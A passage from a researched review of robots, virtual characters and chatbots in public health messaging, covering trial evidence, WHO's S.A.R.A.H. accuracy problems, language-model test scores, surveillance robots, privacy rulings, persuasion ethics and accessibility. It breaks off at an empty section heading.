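Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, made the comparison that the French trial lacked. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether they had. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups of about 324:

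- One group received no message.
- One group spent at least three minutes on official health information of about 600 to 700 words.
- Two groups spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, a language model. It had instructions to encourage vaccination and knew each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version used its default style, often with paragraphs and bullet points. The other was conversational and wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

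Parents rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year, from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences from the group with no message, in standard deviations where it gives a number:

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
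| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | Still higher | No significant difference |

None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had received the vaccine. Sehgal and colleagues point out that 45 days may be too short for parents to arrange an appointment, and that the trial was slightly smaller than planned. But the chatbots, which could answer each parent's own concern, had no visible advantage over a well-written page that was the same for everyone in a country.

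The conversational version of the chatbot is the closest this trial came to testing a face. The researchers chose its style because earlier work had found that informal cues can strengthen social presence, the feeling of talking to a real person. It had the smallest immediate effect, and parents rated it as less effective than the official information. Its tone may not be the reason for these results, because it also produced less text, about 370 words per conversation compared with 820 for the default chatbot. Parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the official page, but it did not change their intentions any more than the page did.

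More parents also left the chatbot groups early. Of those who began the session, 13% in the default group and 11% in the conversational group left before answering the main question, compared with 3% to 4% in the other two groups. The researchers paid participants the equivalent of $18 an hour, so unpaid visitors might leave even sooner, though people who seek out a chatbot may have more reason to stay.

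Sehgal and colleagues describe two HPV trials with better results for chatbots. In an American trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 increased parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. In a Chinese trial, parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who received no intervention. The Chinese result is evidence that a chatbot can affect behavior as well as intentions, but not that it works better than a brochure.

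None of these vaccine trials compared the same words with and without a face. They show that text can change stated intentions without a face, but not that a face adds nothing. Before paying for an animated character, a health agency would have good reason to test whether it works better than a clear page of text.

### Doctors on video

Studies of human messengers give some idea of what a machine could achieve. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (2021), Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues tested videos of doctors on 18,223 Black and White American adults without a college degree. In August and September 2020, about four-fifths watched three short videos about COVID-19 symptoms, case numbers and distancing. The others watched doctors talk about exercise, sugar and sleep.

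| Outcome | Effect of the COVID-19 videos | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about COVID-19 | 11% fewer | 9% to 13% fewer |
| Links to more information that people wanted | 5% more | 1% to 11% more |
| Price people would pay for masks | $0.50 more | $0.15 to $0.85 more |
| Reported lapses in precautions | 4% fewer | 8% fewer to 1% more |

The price participants put on masks is the closest the trial came to observing behaviour. They had a chance of winning either a coupon for masks or a gift card, under rules that rewarded them for stating honestly what the masks were worth to them. The last row comes from about 6,000 people who answered a second survey a few days later. Its result is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the abstract's conclusion lists self-reported behaviour among the improvements.

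Real doctors clearly improved people's knowledge, but it is uncertain whether they changed the precautions people took, even though the trial was large enough to detect very small effects. By that standard, any measurable effect on behaviour from a virtual doctor's short message would be a good result. The comparison is rough, because many adults in the trial had probably heard the same advice for months.

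Everyone in the trial saw a doctor, so it cannot show what a doctor's face adds to the words. Each participant saw either Black or White doctors, and the doctors' race made no detectable difference to the effect on knowledge or individual behaviour. This is a reason for caution about putting a lot of effort into a character's appearance. It applies less to Clara, whose tailoring went beyond appearance.

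*The Use of Robots in the Workplace* describes a more direct comparison between a robot and a person. Participants chose a goal, such as exercising more or managing stress. The researchers then randomly assigned them to eight weekly sessions with either a robot or a person. Because of the pandemic, all sessions took place by video call. If Li is right about physical presence, the video calls removed the robot's main advantage, so the study cannot show how a robot in the room compares with a person.

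### Reach and cost

At a door, a robot's main advantage may be that people notice it at the right moment. Hansen, Gahner Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Nudging hand hygiene compliance*, got a similar rise in sanitizer use without a robot. Their observers watched visitors enter a large Danish hospital in 2019 and counted how many used the dispenser:

| Arrangement | Visitors who used it |
|---|---|
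| Dispenser in its usual place by the reception desk | 0.4% |
| Same place, with a pink sign reading "SANITIZER" | 1.0% |
| In visitors' path inside the entrance, no sign | 1.4% |
| In visitors' path, with the sign | 11.8% |
| In front of the entrance doors, with the sign and a line of pink tape on the ground | 19.7% |

The last arrangement raised use by 19 percentage points, close to the 22 points for one robot in Osaka. The places, years and starting levels differ too much to rank the two results, and Hansen and colleagues tried most arrangements for only four days each. But a robot needs to do noticeably better than a sign and tape to justify its price. When the observers returned in spring 2021, 47.6% of visitors used the dispenser in front of the doors. They had not counted use during the pandemic without the sign and tape, so they could not tell how much of this was due to fear of COVID-19.

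Few of these studies give prices, but the differences in reach are clear. Torres and colleagues assigned more than 16,000 people to the COVID-19 videos within a month. They call the videos inexpensive and argue that effects as small as 0.05 standard deviations would justify using them more widely. van Baal and colleagues expect each additional chatbot user to cost very little once the system is running. A robot can serve only the people who come near it, and the 2026 review describes social robots as fragile, costly and hard to deploy outside the laboratory.

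Chatbots are limited in a different way because someone has to start the conversation. Van Baal and colleagues think chatbots are unlikely to be useful when the risk is high but the public is not worried. A robot or a sign at the door can reach people who would not look for advice.

Deng and colleagues sensibly suggest that agents without a body should suffice for giving information, as at a kiosk, and that physical robots are more useful where a relationship matters, as with a companion at home. By that reasoning, a robot that care home residents already know is easier to justify than one that recites the rules at a shop entrance.

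## Wrong and outdated advice

A robot or virtual character can give wrong advice because its information is out of date, the software picks the wrong answer, or a language model makes something up. WHO has tried a scripted virtual health worker, Florence, and then a generative one, S.A.R.A.H. Within weeks of S.A.R.A.H.'s launch, a journalist reported wrong and missing answers. Language models have improved since then, but in a 2025 test of free-form answers, the best model still gave wrong answers to about one in seven questions about guidance for the general public.

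### How a change in guidance becomes a wrong answer

On 27 July 2021, the CDC reversed its May advice and asked vaccinated Americans to wear masks indoors again wherever the virus was surging. Suppose that on 28 July a vaccinated woman in a county with a surge asks an agent whether she needs a mask in the supermarket. The answer has just changed from no to yes, and she will hear the new one only if several things go right:

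1. Staff notice the change and work out which of the agent's answers it affects.
2. They rewrite those answers, or replace the documents the agent draws on, in every language.
3. The software finds the right answer or composes one from the right document.
4. The answer keeps its conditions, in this case "indoors" and "wherever the virus is surging".

A scripted agent usually fails at the first two steps. Until somebody edits the stored answer, everyone who asks gets the old one in the same confident voice. The 37 organisations in IBM's study each averaged about 1,400 messages a day. If one message in 100 stated the mask rule, a week's delay would mean about 100 wrong answers from each agent. Staff might also correct the answer about masks but overlook another about shopping, so that the agent gives conflicting advice. The new rule also depends on where the woman lives, so the script now has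 to ask for her county and look up the local figures, or leave her to look them up herself.

A generative agent can fail in more ways. If its training data ended in June 2021, it has no information about the July change. If the data ran to September, it includes both rules and the advice from 2020, and the agent may give either rule or a mixture that no agency issued.

Developers can reduce this problem with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of approved documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. But the search may favour passages that resemble the question over more recent ones. If staff add the July page without removing the May one, the closest match might be the May passage about what vaccinated people can do without a mask. Even if the search finds the right page, the model could leave out the condition about surges.

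An error in a scripted agent's advice is easier to find and fix, because the agent repeats the same sentence every time and one edit corrects it for everybody. A generative agent may answer the same question differently for two people, so a tester who gets the right answer can't be sure that the next user will.

### Florence and S.A.R.A.H.

Florence's script covered what to do after vaccination, and American advice on that subject changed twice in 2021. In the survey by Loveys and colleagues, users rated Florence's information and advice 3.21 out of 4 on average. The rating doesn't show that the information was correct, because people who ask a health agency a question usually don't know the answer. Some users disliked the script, and one complained that "you can only ask fixed questions".

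WHO launched S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) on 2 April 2024. It spoke eight languages and mainly discussed healthy habits and mental health. In its announcement, WHO (2024) said that generative AI would help S.A.R.A.H. give "more accurate responses in real-time" than a script could. On its website, however, WHO warned that the responses "may not always be accurate".

Nix (2024), in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*, a Bloomberg report from 18 April, describes three failures:

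- **An outdated answer.** Asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. replied that it was still in clinical trials. The agency had approved it in January 2023.
- **A delayed answer.** Asked whether deaths from hepatitis were increasing, S.A.R.A.H. gave no details from a recent WHO report until the user told it to check WHO's website.
- **No answer.** It could not tell a radiologist where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

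The lecanemab error is easy to explain because, according to Nix, S.A.R.A.H. used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, 16 months before the drug's approval. WHO had also programmed S.A.R.A.H. not to discuss specific drugs, but that safeguard failed. The hepatitis case is more worrying for a health agency because the correct information was in WHO's own report and S.A.R.A.H. didn't use it at first.

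WHO told Nix that it was checking whether there was a lag in updates. Alain Labrique, its director of digital health and innovation, said such technologies could not yet replace advice from a trained professional. Nix does not report how many questions S.A.R.A.H. answered correctly, so these examples of failure can't be used to estimate how often it went wrong, and none of them concerned COVID-19.

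### Testing S.A.R.A.H.'s answers

In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) asked S.A.R.A.H. 12 questions based on popular Google searches about quitting smoking. They scored each answer on nine items, such as whether it recommended nicotine replacement and whether it was free of misinformation. They also tested two chatbots of their own: BeFreeGPT, which could draw on official American guidance, and BasicGPT, which had no special documents.

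S.A.R.A.H. met 72% of the items, compared with 50% for BeFreeGPT and 48% for BasicGPT, a plain chatbot. Most of S.A.R.A.H.'s lead over BasicGPT came from the three of the nine items that measured how it talked: clear language, empathy and keeping the conversation going. It did extremely well on these. On the six items about the advice itself, it averaged 60%, only slightly better than BasicGPT's 56%.

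Eleven of S.A.R.A.H.'s 12 answers contained no misinformation. With so few answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Omissions were more common. Only two of the 12 answers mentioned prescription drugs other than nicotine replacement, and only half explained how to handle cravings. Abroms and colleagues asked each question once and scored only the first 150 words, so a longer conversation might have included some of the missing advice.

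In a tougher test, Germani and colleagues gave S.A.R.A.H. ten statements containing health misinformation instead of questions, according to the scoping review *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*. Some of its replies changed the subject or offered no relevant evidence against the claim. The reviewers also report a lack of empathy in some replies, whereas Abroms and colleagues found empathy in 11 of 12. The different tasks may explain this, since it is easier to be warm to someone who wants to quit smoking than to someone who has just repeated a false claim.

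None of this research measured whether S.A.R.A.H. changed what users believed or did. More than 40,000 people had used it by the time Abroms and colleagues published their study, but that study and Germani's assessed only its answers. The evaluation of Florence didn't cover what users did afterwards either, and one of its authors, Mark Sagar, had co-founded the company that built the character.

### When the supplier fails

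S.A.R.A.H. is no longer open to the public. In July 2026, the project's web page, WHO's *S.A.R.A.H*, described it in the past tense as a research prototype "not currently in active public deployment". The page mentioned "iterative evaluation" but gave no results, and it didn't explain when or why the service closed.

Soul Machines, which built the animated figure for both characters, has since collapsed. The company had raised more than US$135 million, but its founders left and it appeared to have cut its staff drastically (Keall, *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in*). Receivers from the accounting firm KPMG took over on 5 February 2026 and were looking for buyers (Hunter, 2026, *Soul Machines in receivership*). By April, it owed creditors more than $19.5 million, presumably in New Zealand dollars (NBR, 2026, *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership*). WHO has not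 linked the end of S.A.R.A.H. to the company's troubles, and the two may be unrelated.

The collapse still shows how much a health agency can depend on a supplier. UneeQ (2026), a competitor, reported that Soul Machines had announced on its website that it could no longer provide normal services. UneeQ says that customers who switch can usually keep their conversation scripts and stored information, but may not be able to transfer a custom character. UneeQ was trying to win those customers, but the distinction is plausible. An agency that keeps its approved answers as ordinary text outside the supplier's system would still have its advice after losing the character.

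Physical robots can have the same weakness. Gizmodo reported that Moxie, a companion robot for children, would stop working when its maker shut down the online service it relied on. A robot that shuts down can't give outdated advice, but a clinic greeter that plays recorded phrases could keep repeating the rules of 2021 long after the people who wrote the phrases had left.

S.A.R.A.H. also depended on OpenAI for its language model. Nix names GPT-3.5, while Abroms and colleagues list GPT-4o mini, so WHO may have changed models after the launch. A new model can change an agent's answers even if nobody edits the instructions or documents, so the agency has to repeat its tests. Van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) write in *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* that users could not easily tell which model they were talking to.

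### How accurate are newer models?

The errors of April 2024 are a poor guide to the accuracy of newer systems. The most relevant test is the UK Health Security Agency's *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 language models on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 687 British government documents. It also put 760 of the questions to the models without the answer options, as a member of the public would. The models could not search the web.

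| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form, all guidance | Free-form, guidance for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (a small model) | 81% | 19% | 38% |

With seven options, a model can recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced on its own, or rule out the others. Scores fell especially far for some small models when the options were removed. An agency that picks a small model to save money could be badly misled by its multiple-choice score.

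The free-form marking was strict. Another language model compared each answer with the source text and could fail it for adding recommendations that were not in the British guidance, some of which may have been harmless. But Harris and colleagues found that the main problems were answers that omitted or contradicted parts of the guidance, and o1's mistakes were often about timing. In a pandemic, giving the wrong number of days for isolation would be a timing error.

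Five non-specialists also made mistakes, getting 88% of the multiple-choice questions right. They could use a search engine and were encouraged to spend no more than two minutes on each question. The best models did better than these people did with a quick search, at least when the models were given answer options.

By May 2026 this multiple-choice test had become one of the easiest medical tests for AI models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran it on 61 models, including many small ones, which scored 83% on average. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they did not repeat the free-form version. The 86% for public guidance is therefore probably too low for the best models of late 2026, especially those that can search the web, but these studies do not measure the difference.

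Results look much worse when researchers try to provoke errors. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a February 2025 audit of five popular chatbots on subjects where misinformation is common. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the questions pushed the chatbots towards misleading advice, and that 49.6% of their 250 answers were problematic, with 19.6% of the 250 highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. As CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* points out, most people do not ask such loaded questions, so the audit may overstate how often ordinary users get bad advice. The audit is more relevant to people who already believe a rumour and ask a chatbot to confirm it.

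### Does a face make a wrong answer more believable?

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that S.A.R.A.H.'s authoritative tone and polished, human-like appearance could lead users to overestimate its expertise. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it. They analysed the service and drew on focus groups in which 25 people aged 16 to 23 tried it. Participants described its answers as too long, repetitive and sometimes incoherent, so they do not seem to have trusted it blindly.

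The experiments on robots and characters don't settle the question either. In the Drexel University experiment, Pepper's errors reduced trust whether or not the robot gestured. But an error can reduce trust only if people notice it, and someone who asks how long to isolate may have no reason to doubt the answer. Parents in the HPV trial were neutral about trusting the animated doctor, but nobody compared their trust with that of parents who read the same words.

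A face is also only one possible source of misplaced trust. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* cites a warning that people may mistake a chatbot's fluent writing for authority. WHO's name on the page may matter more than the face or the writing.

Even if a face does make people more trusting, the overall effect could be good or bad. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 people one answer each, and 860 of the answers are right, as with o1 on public guidance. If a face makes people 10 percentage points more likely to act on any answer, 86 more people follow good advice and 14 more follow bad advice. The face does more harm than good only if following a wrong answer hurts a person more than about six times as much as following a right one helps. That seems unlikely for a reminder to wear a mask, but it could easily be true for advice about whether chest pain needs an ambulance.

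A useful experiment would give people a mix of right and wrong answers as text, as speech, or as the same speech from an animated face. The main measure would be how much more often people believed the right answers than the wrong ones. If the face increased belief in both equally, it would make the agent more persuasive without helping people spot mistakes.

### Safeguards and their costs

Approved answers are the strongest protection against invented advice, but they limit what users can ask. Approved text can still be wrong, because people make mistakes and text goes out of date. WHO's page about S.A.R.A.H. misspells the supplier's name as "South Machines". Abroms and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a generative agent gives scripted replies to predictable questions that it tends to get wrong, such as whether gummies help people quit smoking.

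Approved sources allow freer conversation but give weaker protection. Researchers have used retrieval to make COVID-19 fact-checking tools more reliable, and in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, Professor Fernández-Pichel says that grounding answers in up-to-date sources could make them significantly more accurate. However, four of BeFreeGPT's 12 answers contained misinformation even though its instructions told it to use official guidance, compared with three for BasicGPT, which had no such guidance. One BeFreeGPT answer recommended switching to vapes, contrary to the guidance.

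A date and a named reviewer for each source would help with changes like the one in July 2021. The agent could state the date of its advice, and the software could block any page that is overdue for review. Reviewing takes the most staff time when guidance changes fastest, which in a pandemic is also when staff are busiest. If nobody reviews a page in time, the agent cannot answer questions that rely on it.

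Refusing to answer prevents some wrong answers but also many right ones. In the British multiple-choice test, GPT-4o was right on 91.8% of the questions it answered but only 80.7% of all questions, so it refused about 12%. If it would have been equally accurate on those, it withheld about 11 correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. Refusal would be easier to justify if the refused questions were harder than the rest, and it would be worthwhile where a mistake could be fatal.

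**Referral to a person** works only if someone is available. Nix reports that S.A.R.A.H. often told users to consult their health-care provider, although WHO hoped such technology would help make up for a shortage of health workers. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues found that when users mentioned suicidal thoughts, S.A.R.A.H. advised them to seek clinical help but gave no specific service to contact. Florence's script gave a far more useful referral, the telephone number of the user's local quitline.

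Warnings are easy to add, but they leave users to check the advice themselves. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues note that WHO told users not to rely on S.A.R.A.H.'s responses as medical advice or even as factually correct. This is honest, but users who have to check every answer against another source might do just as well to consult that source first.

Monitoring finds errors that other safeguards miss. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was actively monitoring S.A.R.A.H. Users could fill in a general survey but had no clear way to report harmful answers. An agency could add a button for reporting them and keep a list of common questions with their current correct answers. Whenever the guidance or the model changed, staff could ask the agent these questions several times in every language. For example, on 28 July 2021, just after US mask guidance changed, an American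 agency should have first asked its agent whether vaccinated people need a mask in the supermarket.

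## Surveillance, pressure and unequal access

Even correct advice can do harm if the machine that gives it records people, pressures them unfairly or reaches only some of them. The evidence is strongest for recording. European courts and regulators found that several camera systems used against COVID-19 broke data-protection law. There is much less evidence about manipulation or about people the machines failed to reach, so most of those harms are plausible but not demonstrated.

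### From giving advice to collecting data

A robot that plays a recording on a timer needs no information about anyone, but one that reminds only people without masks has to look at every face. Once the camera has triggered a message, the organisation running the robot can do several things with the images:

1. **Discard them**, so that nothing remains after the message.
2. **Count people** and keep only the total.
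3. **Stream them** to staff, who can watch individuals.
4. **Identify people**, from their papers or by face recognition, and link the images to a name.

The message can be the same in all four cases, so the person hearing it cannot tell which is happening. A software update could also let a robot that only counts people identify them, with no change in how it looks.

### Spot and Xavier in Singapore

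In May 2020, Singapore tested Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, along 3 kilometres of Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park. The parks board and the government's technology agencies announced the two-week trial in *NParks And SNDGG Trial SPOT Robot For Safe Distancing Operations* (2020) on the website of the digital ministry, MDDI. Spot would play a recorded reminder about safe distancing, and its cameras would estimate how many people were in the park. The agencies promised that the cameras could not track or recognise individuals and would collect no personal data. Staff controlled Spot remotely, and at least one parks officer accompanied it.

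According to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore enforces social distancing* (2020), the robot Spot used a recording of a woman's voice to ask people to "please stand at least one meter apart". Playing the recording didn't require cameras, so Spot's cameras were there for another purpose. According to GovTech's *Navigating a post circuit breaker Singapore with data driven tech*, its team had been developing a mobile sensor platform since before the pandemic and picked Spot because it wanted a robot "packed full of sensors to bring in data".

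David De Cremer of the National University of Singapore told the Los Angeles Times that engineers were also considering a version that would log the distances between visitors and how long they spent together. This could help the robot recognize families, which it should leave alone. But it would also record who spends time together, even without names. There is no evidence that Spot did this during the trial.

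Reactions were mixed. Malay Mail (2020) reported that one visitor told the news agency AFP that Spot was "cute" and useful for judging how crowded the park was, while a local resident called the prospect "chilling". The computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes online commenters who said they would attack such a robot with a hammer or a shotgun. Most of these commenters had seen the robot on video rather than in person, and nobody appears to have surveyed the park's visitors.

 

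A later trial combined health advice with general policing. In September 2021, Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) tested wheeled robots called Xavier for three weeks in the busy Toa Payoh district. According to HTX (2021), the robots detected gatherings of more than five people, which broke the COVID-19 rules of the time, as well as smoking in prohibited areas, illegal street selling, badly parked bicycles, and motorised vehicles on footpaths. When a robot detected one of these, it displayed a message and alerted a control centre, where officers could watch 360-degree video and speak through an intercom.

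During one patrol, Xavier stopped in front of elderly residents watching a chess match and told them to keep a metre apart, according to CBS News' *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior* (2021). The government said it was not using the robots to identify or act against offenders during the trial. This promise was narrower than the one about Spot and did not cover later use. Lee Yi Ting, a digital rights activist, said such devices add to a sense that Singaporeans must watch what they say and do. That effect is plausible, but nobody measured whether residents behaved differently.

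In 2021 Singapore's authorities admitted that police had accessed data from the official contact-tracing system, which caused a rare public backlash. The government then limited police use to cases of clear need in a criminal investigation, according to IAPP's *COVID-19 privacy updates from France, Singapore*. The data did not come from a robot, but the case is a good reason to ask for legal limits before a health robot starts recording.

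Singapore's public agencies have data-protection rules, although a privacy lawyer told CBS News that no privacy law constrains the government. According to MDDI's *Government's personal data protection laws and policies*, the main data-protection act covers the private sector, while public bodies follow a separate act and an internal manual. The main act would therefore bind a shop using Xavier but not a public agency.

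### PGuard in Tunis

Tunisia's interior ministry used PGuard, a four-wheeled robot from the Tunisian company Enova Robotics, to enforce the lockdown that began in March 2020. According to BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020), the robot approached people in the street and asked why they were out. They had to show their identity papers to its camera so that the officers controlling it could check them.

ABC7 New York reported that the ministry's video shows officers speaking through the robot from a remote location. PGuard was therefore more like a police stop by video link than an automatic adviser. It also gave health advice. In one video described in Middle East Eye's *Coronavirus*, it told a woman that everyone had to stay at home to limit the spread of the disease. In another, a man said he was going to buy cigarettes, and the robot told him to get them and hurry home.

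Some Tunisians welcomed the robots, and others thought they moved too slowly to be effective. Enova refused to tell the BBC how many were in use or what they cost. *Tunisia uses robots to police lockdown and tell people to stay home* (Speakman Cordall, 2020) reports that the authorities had detained 197 people for breaking lockdown, but does not link any of these detentions to PGuard. The identity checks are well documented, but it is unclear whether the ministry kept the images.

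Tunisian law gave people few ways to find out what data public bodies held about them. The data-protection law, *Loi organique n° 2004-63 du 27 juillet 2004* (2004), normally requires prior authorisation for video surveillance and clear notices to the public, and it forbids sound recording alongside the video. Public bodies acting for public security are exempt from all three rules. They also do not need consent, and people cannot object or see their data. These bodies must still destroy data they no longer need and correct mistakes that people report, although mistakes are hard to report without access to the data.

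PGuard's cameras covered all directions, and their face-shaped housing made it look friendly, according to Security Middle East's *Robotic police project helps enforce lockdown in Tunisia*. Dinesh Manocha, who worked on the Maryland distancing robot, similarly wanted people to feel that "a friendly companion has come to help them" and not that it had invaded their privacy, Carroll (2021) reports in *Research Asks*. A friendly look may make a robot less frightening, but it doesn't limit what the robot records.

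Newer robots may be able to identify people without asking for their papers, or even being noticed. In March 2026, Kuwait's interior ministry announced plans to put robots connected directly to its face-recognition systems in shopping malls and car parks, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kuwait AI-Powered Robotics Initiative for Public Safety*.

### What courts and regulators decided

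The most useful ruling for advice robots concerns thermal cameras in Lisses, a town near Paris. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, summarises it in *Caméras thermiques à Lisses* (2020). The town had put a fixed camera in a municipal building and used portable ones in schools. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, asked the court to stop both uses.

| | Municipal building | Schools |
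|---|---|---|
| Could people refuse? | Yes, and still go in | No |
| What happened to the result? | No recording, and no town employee saw it | Anyone with an abnormal reading had to leave |
| Decision in June 2020 | The camera could stay | The town had to stop |

The judge decided that the school cameras processed personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, but that the camera in the municipal building did not. The town had neither consent nor a specific legal text to justify the school cameras. By this reasoning, an optional robot that shows a result only to the person in front of it and stores nothing is much easier to defend than one that controls the entrance.

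People also need to know that they can refuse. Nearly half of those who met the mask-checking robot at Ben-Gurion University avoided it, but others may have thought they had to stop. A sign saying "You may walk past" would make the choice clear, although it might also reduce compliance.

Temperature checks can be unlawful even when they come with health advice. In September and October 2020, Charleroi Airport in Belgium used thermal cameras to screen passengers arriving from "red zones" and gave information about COVID-19 to those above 38°C. The airport also screened departing passengers to keep sick travellers out of the departure hall. According to the EDPB's *Temperature checks at Brussels South Charleroi Airport (Belgium)* (2022), the Belgian regulator found that the airport had no valid legal basis for processing this health data, that a ministry protocol was not a clear enough legal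 standard, and that the airport had not informed travellers properly. The regulator fined the airport €100,000, which a court later cut to €25,000.

The regulator also fined Brussels Airport €200,000 for similar checks, according to the EDPB's *Temperature checks at Brussels Airport (Belgium)*. The Brussels Times' *Airport temperature checks break data privacy laws, watchdog says* reported that the cameras there could also detect whether passengers were wearing masks.

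Promises of anonymity can also fail. In January 2021, the French data regulator, CNIL, ruled that police had broken the law by using camera drones to check that people obeyed the lockdown. The police had stored images in which people were easy to identify, CNIL found, according to Reuters' *French watchdog condemns police for unlawful use of drones to patrol lockdown*. The interior ministry said it had since added face-blurring software, but CNIL pointed out that the police could turn it off.

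In *Nice*, a later ruling, the Conseil d'État explains that French law allows video surveillance in public places but does not authorise software to analyse all the images automatically. The city of Nice had used such software to spot illegally parked cars in video from school entrances. A patrol robot that looks for people without masks in a French street could face the same objection.

A 2023 amendment to South Korea's privacy law covers businesses that film identifiable people in public with moving devices, including robots and drones, according to Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024). Chambers and Partners' *Second Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act* explains that one legal way to film is to make it obvious with a light, sound or sign and continue only if people do not refuse. This is practical for a moving robot, which cannot collect signatures, but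 silence is weak evidence of agreement from someone who did not understand the signal or had no other route.

In the European cases, systems that used the same sensors as social robots, for the same purposes, demonstrably breached people's rights, though none of the cases involved a social robot.

### May a robot use pressure?

The argument against using authority, guilt and simulated emotion is that they can give people false reasons to comply. For example, a robot might falsely say it is disappointed or hint at a punishment it cannot impose. Many people would also object to a human doing this, but an organisation can programme a robot to do it to every visitor.

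Augello, Città and colleagues (2021), in *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, built a robot that appealed to mental shortcuts when discussing COVID-19 rules and vaccines. It could appeal to what most people think, cite someone famous for unrelated achievements as an authority, or present a choice as a possible loss. The researchers chose these techniques because they expected people to process them automatically. They argue that such shortcuts are not irrational and can be useful guides. What most people do may be informative, but being famous for something else doesn't make a person a reliable source on vaccines.

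The robot also had an "ethical" setting that took account of a person's circumstances, such as an allergy to mask material. The setting matters because pressure is especially unfair to someone who cannot comply, but a misleading argument is still misleading for everyone else.

The argument for having robots pressure people to wear masks is that people without masks put others at risk. Governments were already fining and detaining people to slow the virus, and a robot with a stern voice is mild by comparison. This is a good answer to the view that all pressure is wrong, but it is much weaker for advice about sugary drinks, which mainly put the drinker at risk. Risk to others also justifies a mask rule more readily than it justifies lying to enforce the rule.

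Three questions help to separate acceptable pressure from manipulation:

- **Disclosure.** Could the robot explain what it is doing? "The university requires masks here" is true and hides nothing. A threat to report people fails if the robot has no way to report them.
- **Consent.** Nobody has to agree personally to a mask rule on a bus. But agreeing to follow the rule is not agreeing to be filmed, or to have a robot build a friendship in order to influence you later.
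- **Refusal.** Can people walk away without losing something they need? In Osaka, people who did not want to meet the sanitizer robots could take another route. In Tunis, people stopped by PGuard had no such choice.

By these standards, a clear statement of a real rule is acceptable, and a firm tone may be too. Simulated hurt is harder to justify, particularly with young children or people with dementia, who may not realise that the hurt isn't real.

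The case for pressuring people also depends on whether pressure works. Augello and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot with many social cues and a strongly emotional voice provoked more resistance than plain text, while a robot with few cues provoked less. If simulated emotion makes people more resistant, the goal of protecting others is a reason to avoid using it.

Techniques that work for human persuaders may not work for robots. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tested one on 102 passers-by in the German town of Goslar. A robot asked some of them to help foreign students every week for two years and, if they refused, asked them to help just once. This sequence can make people feel that they owe a concession. Of the people who heard the large request first, 42% agreed to one of the requests, compared with 51%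 of those who heard only the small one. The difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 points worse to 10 points better). The experiment, which was not about health, gives no evidence that the technique works for robots, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

### Who misses the message

Spot played a recorded reminder, so a deaf visitor would have seen a robot with cameras and received no advice from it. The four-legged robot that Fan's team tested in a Chinese park had the same limitation. Xavier and the Maryland robot displayed text, which does not help people who cannot see or read it. Combining speech and text is an obvious improvement, and pictures can help people who speak another language.

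Average results can hide this kind of exclusion. Suppose 1,000 people pass a talking robot and 50 of them cannot hear it. If the message raises mask wearing by 20 percentage points among the other 950 and does nothing for the 50, the overall rise is 19 points and the trial would look like a success. To detect this, researchers would have to recruit enough deaf and hard-of-hearing people to report their results separately.

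Language can cause the same problem. Singapore has four official languages, but Spot spoke in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Roaming 'robodog' politely tells Singapore park goers to keep apart* (2020). Visitors who did not understand English might have missed the advice, but nobody reported how many missed it. Software can offer more languages, as WHO's S.A.R.A.H. did.

Unlike a phone app, a robot at a door can reach people who have no device. Clara, the virtual character for churches, ran in an app, and WHO's WhatsApp service required a phone with WhatsApp. People without a recent smartphone cannot use such services and are also likely to be missing from the trials that test them. A telephone line or a printed page would reach some of them.

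Other people can receive the message but distrust the sender. A large university logo made the Ben-Gurion robot seem more authoritative in videos, but a police or ministry logo could drive away someone who fears the authorities. If a robot with a camera at a clinic entrance keeps that person away, it has made access to care worse. This harm is plausible, but it would not show up in the compliance figures, which include only people who came in. The French vaccine chatbot partly addressed this distrust by letting users ask why they should trust it and who had paid for it.

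### Touch screens

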